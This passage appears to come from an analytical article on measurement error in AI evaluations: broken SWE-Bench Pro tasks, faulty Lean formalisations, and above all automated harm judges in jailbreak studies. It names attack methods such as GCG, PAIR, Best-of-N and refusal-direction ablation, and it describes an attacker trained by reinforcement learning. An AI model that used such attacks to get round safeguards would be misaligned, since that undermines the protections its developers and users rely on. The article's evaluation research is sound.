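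OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review by software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the other 445 may include more broken tasks. The engineers named lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, which reveal strict tests better than lax ones.

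The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If at least 27.4% of them are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers leave less room for error. Lean, a widely used one, verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. But someone first has to translate the problem into that language, and Lean can't check whether the translation means the same as the original.

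The claim that $(n-1)+1=n$ for every whole number $n$ from 0 upward is true in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0, and for $n=0$ the left side becomes $0+1=1$. A literal translation into Lean is therefore false, and Lean will reject every attempt to prove it, including a correct argument for the original claim. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. One early problem in a benchmark called CombiBench had assumptions that could never all be true at once, so any conclusion followed from them.

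*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants with automatic checks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal certificate that something was wrong. Half of the 398 were in one benchmark that stated problems as axioms, which a program can cite as if they had been proved. The totals don't give an error rate, because many of the variants contain the same problems.

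*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides a better basis for an error rate. The team translated theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed them, then had language models look for mistakes and checked what the models found. They found translation errors for 11 papers, or 22% (95% interval roughly 13% to 35%), and corrected them before release. In a further 7 cases, the theorem as printed was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, so a faithful translation would also have been false.

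Successful proofs can expose such mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system called Aristotle solved a version of a Paul Erdős problem that was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. Unprovable statements are harder to spot, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the statement is hard to prove or false. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were certainly unprovable and had two proof-writing models try both versions. Neither model proved any of the originals, but one proved 3 of the corrected statements and the other proved 2. Repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the models' scores on another benchmark.

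## Automated judges of harmful output compared with human labels

Researchers who attack chatbots usually rely on a learned model to judge whether a reply is harmful, whereas test suites and proof checkers apply fixed rules. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a learned judge early on in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which describes attacks on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A second language model wrote questions for the chatbot, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The researchers reported the share of replies that the classifier flagged.

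The researchers also used the same classifier to train the attacker. Before this training, the attacker generated 500,000 questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%). The researchers then trained the attacker on the questions that had drawn flagged replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a reply is harmful. The reward is about 0.7 for $r=0.5$ and 4.6 for $r=0.99$, so the attacker was rewarded most for replies with the highest $r$. A penalty limited how far reinforcement learning moved the attacker from its starting point.

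| Source of the questions | Replies flagged | Distinct three-word phrases in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without guidance | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacker trained on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 69.1% |

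With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and a typical one asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The 42.3% therefore depends heavily on how the classifier labels replies to one kind of question. In one printed example, the chatbot chooses invisibility because it is "always useful to be able to spy on other people". Readers could disagree about whether that is offensive, but a classifier will give hundreds of similar replies the same label.

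The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on its own test set, but this doesn't show how many of the 18,444 replies it flagged were offensive. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless replies, about half of the flagged replies would be harmless. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier should only pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider missed failures even worse than false alarms.

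Other tests used fixed patterns instead of the classifier. One pattern found numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers in 1,006 replies. Of the 825 distinct numbers, only 32 occurred in the chatbot's training data, and 31 of those looked made up. Whether a number matched the format was not a matter of opinion, but a match was a poor sign of the harm, which would be leaking somebody's real number.

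### People check the flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compares automated judges with human labels on the output of attacks. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in five ways: GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N, PAIR and direct prompting, which sends the unaltered request and samples many replies.

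A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labeled only outputs that scored above 0.5. Best-of-N alone can produce 10,000 replies to one request, and most of them are refusals that would have used up the labeling budget. Labelers saw the original request and the model's output, and rated the output from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

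The paper gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 in others. The larger figure is right because it is the sum of the 2,370 outputs the researchers labeled themselves and the 4,272 that hired labelers did.

A second, much more important discrepancy is that the paper lists 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 is 22% of the total. Either the percentages or the counts are swapped. The paper also states that each grade from 1 to 5 has fewer outputs than the one before. If so, the top three grades can't hold more than 60% of the outputs, so the harmful share can't be 78% and is almost certainly 22%. That would mean StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the labeled outputs it had flagged.

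The labels seem good enough to support this. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be from about 88% to 98%, but errors of that size can't explain a gap this large.

### Near-chance accuracy on a selected set

A judge that called every output harmless would have been right on about 78% of this collection. The researchers therefore drew a sample of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of attack and model. Three of the four judges were right on 51%, 54% and 59% of the sample, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

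Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. On replies to direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The researchers calculated how often a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge that scores at random would get 0.5. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

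The text gives the four judges' average accuracy as 57%, but a figure caption gives 53%. The mean of the three accuracies above is about 55%, so the fourth judge's accuracy would have to be 64% for an overall mean of 57%, or 48% for a mean of 53%. The two averages may also weight the requests differently. Both are close to chance, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

The researchers conclude that judges do little or no better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations. Their data support this only for outputs that one judge has already flagged as harmful, because the sample contained no others. The harmless outputs in the sample are therefore unusually misleading, and the obvious refusals are missing. Suppose that StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and that another judge correctly classifies about 55% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.8%, so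 a study that validated it on all 10,000 could truthfully report high agreement with human labels.

Results from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* fit this explanation. HarmBench's classifier was right on 88.3% of a set of 400 human-labeled replies that included refusals. A second set contained 330 non-refusing replies from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them labeled successful. A version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general language model was right on 93.0% of these, compared with 78% for labeling every reply "failed". So leaving out refusals is not enough to reduce judges to chance. The comparison with the audit is imperfect because the audit used a specially trained version of StrongREJECT, and because each of these two sets came from a team that had also developed one of the judges being compared.

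The narrower finding is still serious because each output wrongly flagged as harmful raises the measured attack success rate. The audit also indicates that running a second judge on the outputs flagged by the first does little to separate real successes from false ones.

### Different criteria or real errors

The labelers graded compliance, so code that fails to run could still get a 5. HarmBench's classifier counts a reply as a success only if it carries out the harmful behavior, and StrongREJECT's written rubric also scores how specific and convincing the reply is. Moderation models such as LlamaGuard-3 judge whether a text contains harmful content, which a reply can do without answering the request. Some of the disagreements in the audit therefore come from different criteria.

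The labeling standard ignores the quality of an answer, which can't explain StrongREJECT's false successes. Labelers put most of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged in the two lowest grades, which cover refusals and replies that avoid the request. If they had also required answers to be useful, they would have counted even fewer outputs as harmful. The standard matters more for the other four judges, because half of the balanced sample is labeled "harmful", and some of those outputs may be useless attempts to comply.

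### Multiplying by judge precision

To correct the published rates, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, as measured by the human labels:

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{reported ASR} \times \text{precision}.$$

The unusual sample helps in measuring StrongREJECT's precision, because precision depends only on the outputs a judge has flagged, and the researchers labeled exactly those.

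The correction changed which attack looked best. In the researchers' main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. For instance, a hypothetical attack with a reported rate of 95% and a precision of 15% drops to about 14%, while one with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% drops to 30%.

The formula assumes that each broken request rests on a single flagged output. If a request has $k$ flagged outputs, and each is real with probability $\pi$ independently of the others, the chance that at least one is real is

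$$1-(1-\pi)^k.$$

If 20% of flagged outputs are actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged output is harmful is 20% for one output, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. But outputs for the same request resemble each other, so the errors may not be independent. If a judge misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance, it may flag ten outputs with the same error, and the additional flags would add no evidence of harm.

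Multiplying by precision also removes false successes without adding back the missed ones, which the audit couldn't find because nobody labeled the outputs that StrongREJECT hadn't flagged. For 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, the published scores of one judge, JailbreakBench, imply that it flagged about 85, 55 rightly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. The true success rate by the human labels is 22.1%. The judge's uncorrected rate is 25.8%, and multiplying by precision lowers it to 16.7%, which is further from the true rate.

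For some judges, missed successes are a larger problem than false alarms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judges on 600 human-labeled examples. The judges agreed with people on 89.0% of the examples, wrongly flagging 2.3% of the failed attempts and missing 23.6% of the real successes. These figures imply that about 41% of the examples were real successes and that the judges counted only 33%. Multiplying the judges' count by their precision, about 96%, would lower it further, to 31%.

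Missed successes have an even larger effect when a study sets a high bar. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. If the judges' error rates were the same for every attack, the true success rate $x$ that produces a measured 75% would satisfy

$$0.764\,x + 0.023\,(1-x) = 0.75,$$

which gives $x\approx 98\%$. An attack that really worked on 95% of requests would on average fall just short of the bar. The error rates probably vary between subject areas and target models, so the effect on any single attack could be larger or smaller.

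### False successes from repeated sampling

Best-of-N has the lowest corrected rate because it gives the judge so many chances to err. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies had a 39.5% chance of at least one false success in 50 of them. Even an error rate of 0.1% makes a judge unreliable at the scale of Best-of-N, if its errors are again independent:

| Replies drawn | Chance of at least one false success | Expected number of false successes |
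|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

To keep the chance below 5% at 10,000 replies, the judge would have to misjudge fewer than about one in 200,000 harmless replies. An ordinary set of human labels is too small to confirm this. If a judge makes no errors on $n$ labeled replies, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly $3/n$, so researchers would need around 600,000 labeled harmless replies, all judged correctly.

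Independence is a strong assumption. If the judge instead always errs on the replies to one request in a thousand and never on the others, its average error rate is still 0.1%, but the inflation stays at 0.1% of requests however many replies are drawn. Real judges are presumably somewhere in between. If half of the requests have an error rate of 0.2% and the other half have none, 43% of requests will have a false success after 1,000 replies. Judge accuracy varied a great deal between requests in the audit, which suggests that the independent case overstates the problem.

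Repeated sampling produces more real successes as well as more false flags. Suppose a target model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 replies on average, and a judge flags every real success but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other replies. Over 10,000 replies, there is a 63% chance that the model complies at least once. But the first reply the judge flags is real only 9% of the time, because false flags are ten times as common as correct ones. A study that counts the attack as successful may therefore be right that the model can be made to comply, but cite a harmless reply as evidence.

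If the model answers a request 5% of the time, the same judge's first flag is correct 98% of the time. Short searches succeed mostly on such easy requests. Longer searches also flag outputs for requests that the model almost always refuses, and most of those flags are false. Precision measured on a short search will therefore be too high for a long one.

### Judges that are wrong together

As with reward-model ensembles, a vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures their agreement with a concordance score. If a share $p$ of the judges calls an output harmful, the score is

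$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19, and an even split 0. The researchers averaged this agreement score over all outputs for each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. The judges' average scores on Llama's outputs didn't clearly correlate with the human grades either.

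A second test measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. The judges with overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59% were right on 23%, 17% and 30% of these, respectively. On outputs that exactly one of the other three had judged correctly, the four judges' accuracies ranged from 34% to 45%. The researchers take this as evidence that some outputs are difficult for judges in general. They released a test set called JudgeStressTest, containing 971 outputs that at most one judge got right. If those come from the balanced sample of 2,746, they make up 35% of it. With four independent judges that were each right 55% of the time, the expected share would be about 24%.

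The judges' errors clearly overlap, but a shared tendency to answer "harmful" could explain this even if they don't misread the same passages. Suppose each of four judges flags 80% of outputs at random, so that on a balanced sample each is right half the time. Three of them will often all flag a harmless output and will hardly ever all pass a harmful one, so about 98% of the outputs that all three misjudge are harmless. The fourth judge passes only a fifth of harmless outputs, so its accuracy on these outputs falls to 21%. Where exactly one of the three is right, the fourth judge's accuracy is 32%. These figures are close to the measured ones. A shared tendency is plausible here, since StrongREJECT had picked the outputs because they looked harmful. The averages don't distinguish it from shared misreadings, and a majority vote would correct neither.

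The researchers also propose a more reliable benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. But they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. With about 27 outputs per request, picking the top 41 would raise the average by about 5 to 9 points even if all 100 requests were equally easy to judge, so part of the gain would probably disappear with fresh labels. Removing hard-to-judge requests also changes what the benchmark measures. Misinformation, for example, may be harder to judge than violence without being less harmful.

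### One attack, from 6% to 88%

Changing the judge can alter a result far more than most new attacks do. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran the I-GCG attack on Qwen2-7B-Instruct with 50 harmful requests, then asked a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each reply complied. With identical wording for the judge's question, the attack success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge, 10% with Ministral 3 8B, and 88% with Gemma 4 12B.

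| Attack | Qwen as judge | Ministral as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| PAIR | 8% | 68% | 84% |
| I-GCG | 6% | 10% | 88% |
| SlotGCG | 4% | 12% | 78% |

Each figure comes from a separate run in which the judging model also served as the in-loop judge. The judge therefore affected both which replies the attack found and how many of them counted as successes, and the table does not separate these effects.

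Davis and colleagues provide some of the data needed to separate these effects. They had the same three models judge two fixed sets of human-labeled replies, neither of which came from attacks guided by these judges. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Fixed set | Harmful according to people | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Ministral | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 596 replies | 45% | 1% | 3% | 36% |
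| StrongREJECT, 1,361 replies | 21% | 1% | 2% | 20% |

Judges differ enormously in how many attacks they count as successful, and their errors here are mostly missed successes. Qwen flagged only about 4 of the 270 HarmBench replies that people called harmful, so a study that relied on it would report that nearly every attack had failed. Gemma flagged nearly as many StrongREJECT replies as people did, but only 61% of those it flagged were real successes, and it missed somewhat more successes than it wrongly added.

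These fixed sets can also test whether the count explains the attack results. Gemma flagged 59% of the HarmBench replies that people called harmful and 18% of the others. If those rates held, it would flag between 18% and 59% of any set of replies, however many were harmful. It flagged 88% of the I-GCG replies, which is above that range. Ministral's range is 2% to 3%, but it flagged 68% of the PAIR replies.

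The search is a likely cause of these differences. In this study, PAIR asked the judging model for a rating from 1 to 10 after each attempt and then revised the prompt, so the search moved toward whatever that model rated highly. PAP rewrites the request only once, so the judge has much less influence on it. PAP's results of 0%, 2% and 64% are roughly what the count alone would produce if most of its replies were real successes, given the margin of error for 50 requests. But the attacked model and the requests also differed from those behind the fixed sets, and judges may recognize some replies more easily than others.

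A cleaner experiment would save the replies from all three runs of an attack and have every model judge every set. Differences between judges on the same replies would then come from how the judges count successes. People could also label the replies, and comparing the runs by those labels would show whether one in-loop judge had led the attack to more real successes than another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the earlier audit, lists PAIR among the attacks that operate without judge feedback, but its own description of PAIR includes feedback from a safety judge. Davis and colleagues also state that PAIR needs a judge's score at every step. If the audit ran PAIR this way, PAIR is a poor baseline for attacks that don't exploit judges.

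The audit also tracked human grades over the course of several attacks and found that the outputs didn't become more harmful as the search went on. The attacks might have only raised the judge's scores, but StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals from the data, so the comparison would have missed an attack that turned refusals into compliance. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly make a model less likely to refuse, without making its answers more harmful.

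### Guessing the request from the reply

Davis and colleagues propose the semantic reconstruction game, a judge that depends less on its underlying model. A language model first reads only the reply and writes down the request that its contents would answer, leaving out anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. In a separate query, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but are for something different. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and chooses whichever is equivalent to the original, or neither. The reply counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

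In one example, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without being noticed. The reply begins with "Certainly" but explains how to investigate a hacked wallet. An ordinary judge labeled this a success. In the game, the request reconstructed from the reply would be about investigating a break-in, which doesn't match the original request.

With the game, the success rate of I-GCG ranged from 36% to 48% across the three judging models, a spread of 12 points instead of 82. For the four attacks in the table above, the spread was 12 to 28 points. The game made the judging models much more consistent, but they still undercounted successes. On the HarmBench replies, they flagged 20–36%, compared with 45% for people, and missed 29–61% of the real successes, depending on the model.

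The game counted 19–22% of the StrongREJECT replies as successes, close to the correct figure of 21%. Only 63–68% of the successes it counted were real, but these false successes were nearly canceled out by the real ones it missed. The researchers describe the game as deliberately conservative, but with Qwen and Gemma it produced more false successes than missed ones on this set.

They also derive limits for how far the game can be trusted. Let $\alpha$ be the largest share of successful replies from which the request can't be reconstructed, $\beta$ the largest share of failed replies that reveal it anyway, and $r$ the rate of correct reconstructions, estimated from the comparisons. The true success rate $\varphi$ then satisfies

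$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta} \le \varphi \le \frac{r}{1-\alpha}.$$

In a test on a third set of replies, $\alpha$ averaged about 0.4, while $\beta$ was about 0.06 for incoherent replies and close to zero for refusals. With $r=0.42$, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.06$, the true rate could be from 38% to 70%. Most of that uncertainty comes from $\alpha$, because a reply can give an attacker much of what they requested and still be too incomplete to reveal the request.

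## Correcting a success rate with human labels

People can rarely label every output of an attack, but they can label a sample, measure the judge's errors on it, and use those errors to correct the judge's count for the rest. This works only if the judge errs in the same way on the unlabeled outputs. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same outputs and labeled 1,040 of those outputs by hand, so their data can test this condition.

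### Criteria taken from elsewhere

The same study reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 report an ASR, but only 5 develop their own definition of harm. 23 adopt a definition from earlier work, 18 leave the definition to the model that judges the outputs, and 23 give none. Some papers fall into more than one group.

Classifiers judge the outputs in 39 of the papers, prompted language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14, and people in 13, often in combination. In most of the papers, an inherited dataset, classifier or prompt therefore determines what counts as a success. With one of the inherited prompts, a language model rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 without being given a definition of harm or the request that the output was answering.

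The review covers published conference and journal papers that call their work red teaming, so preprints and company reports may differ.

### Eight evaluators on identical outputs

For the comparison, Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the request, and refusal-direction ablation suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The first author labeled all the GCG outputs under a guideline fixed in advance, without seeing any evaluator's verdict.

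The evaluators were a list of 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four prompts. Under the phrase list, an output counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases. The table gives the GCG results, with false and missed successes determined by comparison with the human labels and combined across both models.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | False successes (of 992 failures) | Missed successes (of 48) |
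|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 24 | 7 |
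| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 8 | 9 |

The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama-3 outputs. HarmBench's classifier labeled 10 of them as successes, and OpenAI Moderation labeled 40.

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 outputs and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which contain 39 of the 48 human-labeled successes. Of the other 9 successes, at most 3 can be among the 918 unanimous rejections, because Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 successes. The remaining 6 to 9 are among the 10 outputs that every evaluator accepted, so the annotator rejected at least one of those.

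According to the human labels, GCG worked about equally well on Llama-2 and Llama-3, and six of the eight evaluators put the two success rates within one percentage point of each other. The other two evaluators gave opposite rankings, so a paper that used only one of these evaluators could have reported either model as the safer one, depending on which it chose. HarmBench's classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, mainly because it missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3. Fourteen of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable because it flagged 34 Llama-3 outputs that the annotator had rejected, 32 of which contained a refusal phrase.

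With 520 outputs per model, chance could explain part of these gaps. Wan and colleagues tested the difference between the models under each evaluator. After they adjusted for the number of tests, the gap remained statistically significant under OpenAI Moderation but not under the HarmBench classifier.

The threshold for success also affected the ASR. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top rating gave 1.3%. With the prompt that used a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR varied much less across thresholds, from 5.6% to 6.2%, because GPT-4o rarely used the middle of that scale.

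Large differences survived any choice of evaluator. Every evaluator found refusal-direction ablation far more successful than GCG, by between 58 and 91 points.

### A correction for both kinds of error

Suppose a share $t$ of outputs are real successes. The judge wrongly counts a share $a$ of the failures and misses a share $b$ of the successes. The share it counts as successful is then

$$q = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a.$$

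Solving for $t$ gives the corrected rate:

$$t = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The numerator subtracts the false successes that the judge would count even if every attack failed, and dividing by the denominator corrects for the real successes that the judge misses. If $a+b=1$, the judge counts the same share of outputs whether or not attacks succeed, so the denominator is zero and the count contains no information about $t$.

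The formula comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead multiplies the count of successes by the judge's precision, which removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones the judge missed.

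Wan and colleagues don't apply this correction, but their appendix has the counts it requires. HarmBench's classifier counted 6 of the 992 failures as successes and missed 21 of the 48 successes, so $a=0.6\%$ and $b=43.75\%$. It counted 23 of 520 outputs as successes for Llama-2 and 10 of 520 for Llama-3.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's count | 4.4% | 1.9% | 2.5 points |
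| After correction | 6.9% | 2.4% | 4.5 points |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | −0.8 points |

The correction nearly doubled a gap that doesn't exist in the human labels. Using the same $a$ and $b$ for both models divides any difference between their rates by $1-a-b$, here 0.56, so the gap had to widen. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, a shared correction can't reverse a ranking, so it can't fix an incorrect ranking from the judge.

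The classifier's errors differed between the models. It missed 5 of 22 successes against Llama-2 (23%) and 16 of 26 against Llama-3 (62%), and all 6 of its false successes were Llama-2 outputs. If the true miss rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gives 4.2% and 5.0%, which match the human-labeled success rates exactly because the error rates were calculated from the same labels.

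The correction is worse with OpenAI Moderation's pooled error rates, $a=4.5\%$ and $b=72.9\%$, which give corrected rates of 14.0% for Llama-3 and −4.8% for Llama-2. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

The same check shows that error rates don't carry over from one attack to another. HarmBench's classifier counted 88.7% of the refusal-direction outputs from Llama-2 as successes. With the error rates measured on GCG, the corrected ASR would be 158%. A classifier that misses 44% of successes can't count 88.7% of outputs as successes unless it also accepts most of the failures. So it must have missed far fewer successes here, perhaps because a model that no longer refuses gives answers that are easier to recognize as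 harmful.

### Errors that differ between models

Chouldechova and colleagues anticipated this problem with a hypothetical example. Attacks on each of two systems succeed half of the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the outputs from each. The expected ASR based on the judge's labels is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the bias.

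Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed a jailbreak method, noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. For example, an attack that adds nonsense characters to a request may produce more of the confused replies that some judges count as successes.

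A correction therefore needs separate labels for each combination of model and attack, and the rarer successes are, the more outputs people have to label. Measuring a miss rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 real successes. If 5% of attacks succeed, researchers would have to label roughly 1,900 randomly chosen outputs per combination to find that many. Even with Wan and colleagues' pooled sample, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate could be anywhere from 31% to 58%. This uncertainty alone would put the corrected success rate for Llama-2 between 5.6% and 9.2%.

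*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate of a model's performance and lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. For the HarmBench classifier, responses to misinformation requests would be an obvious group. Giving them a separate error rate would remove the bias if the classifier missed misinformation equally often from both models, but not if Llama-3 wrote a kind of fake news that the classifier missed more often.

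### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids estimating $a$ and $b$ separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. Applied to an ASR, it has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ outputs at random and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on those outputs and on $N$ others that nobody has labeled.
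3. Calculate the judge's average error on the labeled outputs, that is, its success rate minus the human one.
4. Subtract this error from the judge's success rate on the unlabeled outputs.

Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge counts output $i$ as a success and 0 otherwise, and let $H_i$ be the same for the human label. The estimate is

$$\hat t = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabeled}}J_i}_{\text{judge's rate}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{labeled}}(J_i-H_i)}_{\text{judge's average error}},$$

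and its 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J-H)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N}}.$$

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because step 4 removes the judge's bias. A better judge only makes the margin smaller. With many unlabeled outputs, the second term almost disappears, and the margin depends on how much the judge's errors vary.

In the earlier example of the HarmBench classifier and Llama-3, the classifier counted 10 successes among the 520 labeled outputs and the annotator counted 26, so the classifier's average error is −3.1 points. If the researchers collect another 10,000 outputs from the same attack and the classifier counts 2.0% of them as successes, the corrected rate is 5.1%, with a margin of 1.5 points. The 520 labels alone would give 5.0%, with a margin of 1.9 points. Reaching a margin of 1.5 points without the classifier would take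 about 800 labels, so even a judge that misses most successes can save some labeling work.

Using OpenAI Moderation as the judge would make the estimate less precise than using no judge at all. Its errors on the labeled Llama-3 outputs vary so much that the margin grows to 2.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting the method to the quality of the predictions. For averages, it mixes the corrected estimate with the plain human average, giving the corrected estimate a weight $\lambda$. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For OpenAI Moderation it would be about 0.1, so the judge would barely affect the final estimate.

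Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labeled and unlabeled outputs are random samples from the same source, although they extend the method to some cases where the sources differ. Pooling the two Llama models violates this assumption. The HarmBench classifier's average error over all 1,040 outputs is −1.4 points. Correcting for it would raise Llama-2's success rate to 5.9% and Llama-3's to 3.4%, leaving the false gap of 2.5 points between them unchanged.

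The judge must also be independent of the labeled sample. If researchers adjust a judge's prompt until it matches their labels, it will make fewer errors on those labels than on new outputs, and the correction will be too small. They would then need a fresh labeled sample for step 1. An attack that uses the judge during its search also needs fresh labels, because the search changes which outputs the judge evaluates.

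### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any such method can save. They show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, the labels are worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many as they would be without the judge. If $\rho=0.5$, for example, 300 labels are as good as 400. Their main result is that this factor can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. At best, the judge halves the number of labels needed.

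The best case shows why. Suppose attacks succeed on a share $u$ of outputs, less than half, and the judge is wrong on at least as large a share. The most informative judge of this kind finds every real success and makes only false alarms, as few as possible. It then counts a share $2u$ as successes, and half of those are false. This gives

$$\rho^2=\frac{1-2u}{2(1-u)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=2(1-u).$$

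If 5% of attacks succeed, the factor is 1.9. It approaches 2 only as successes become very rare.

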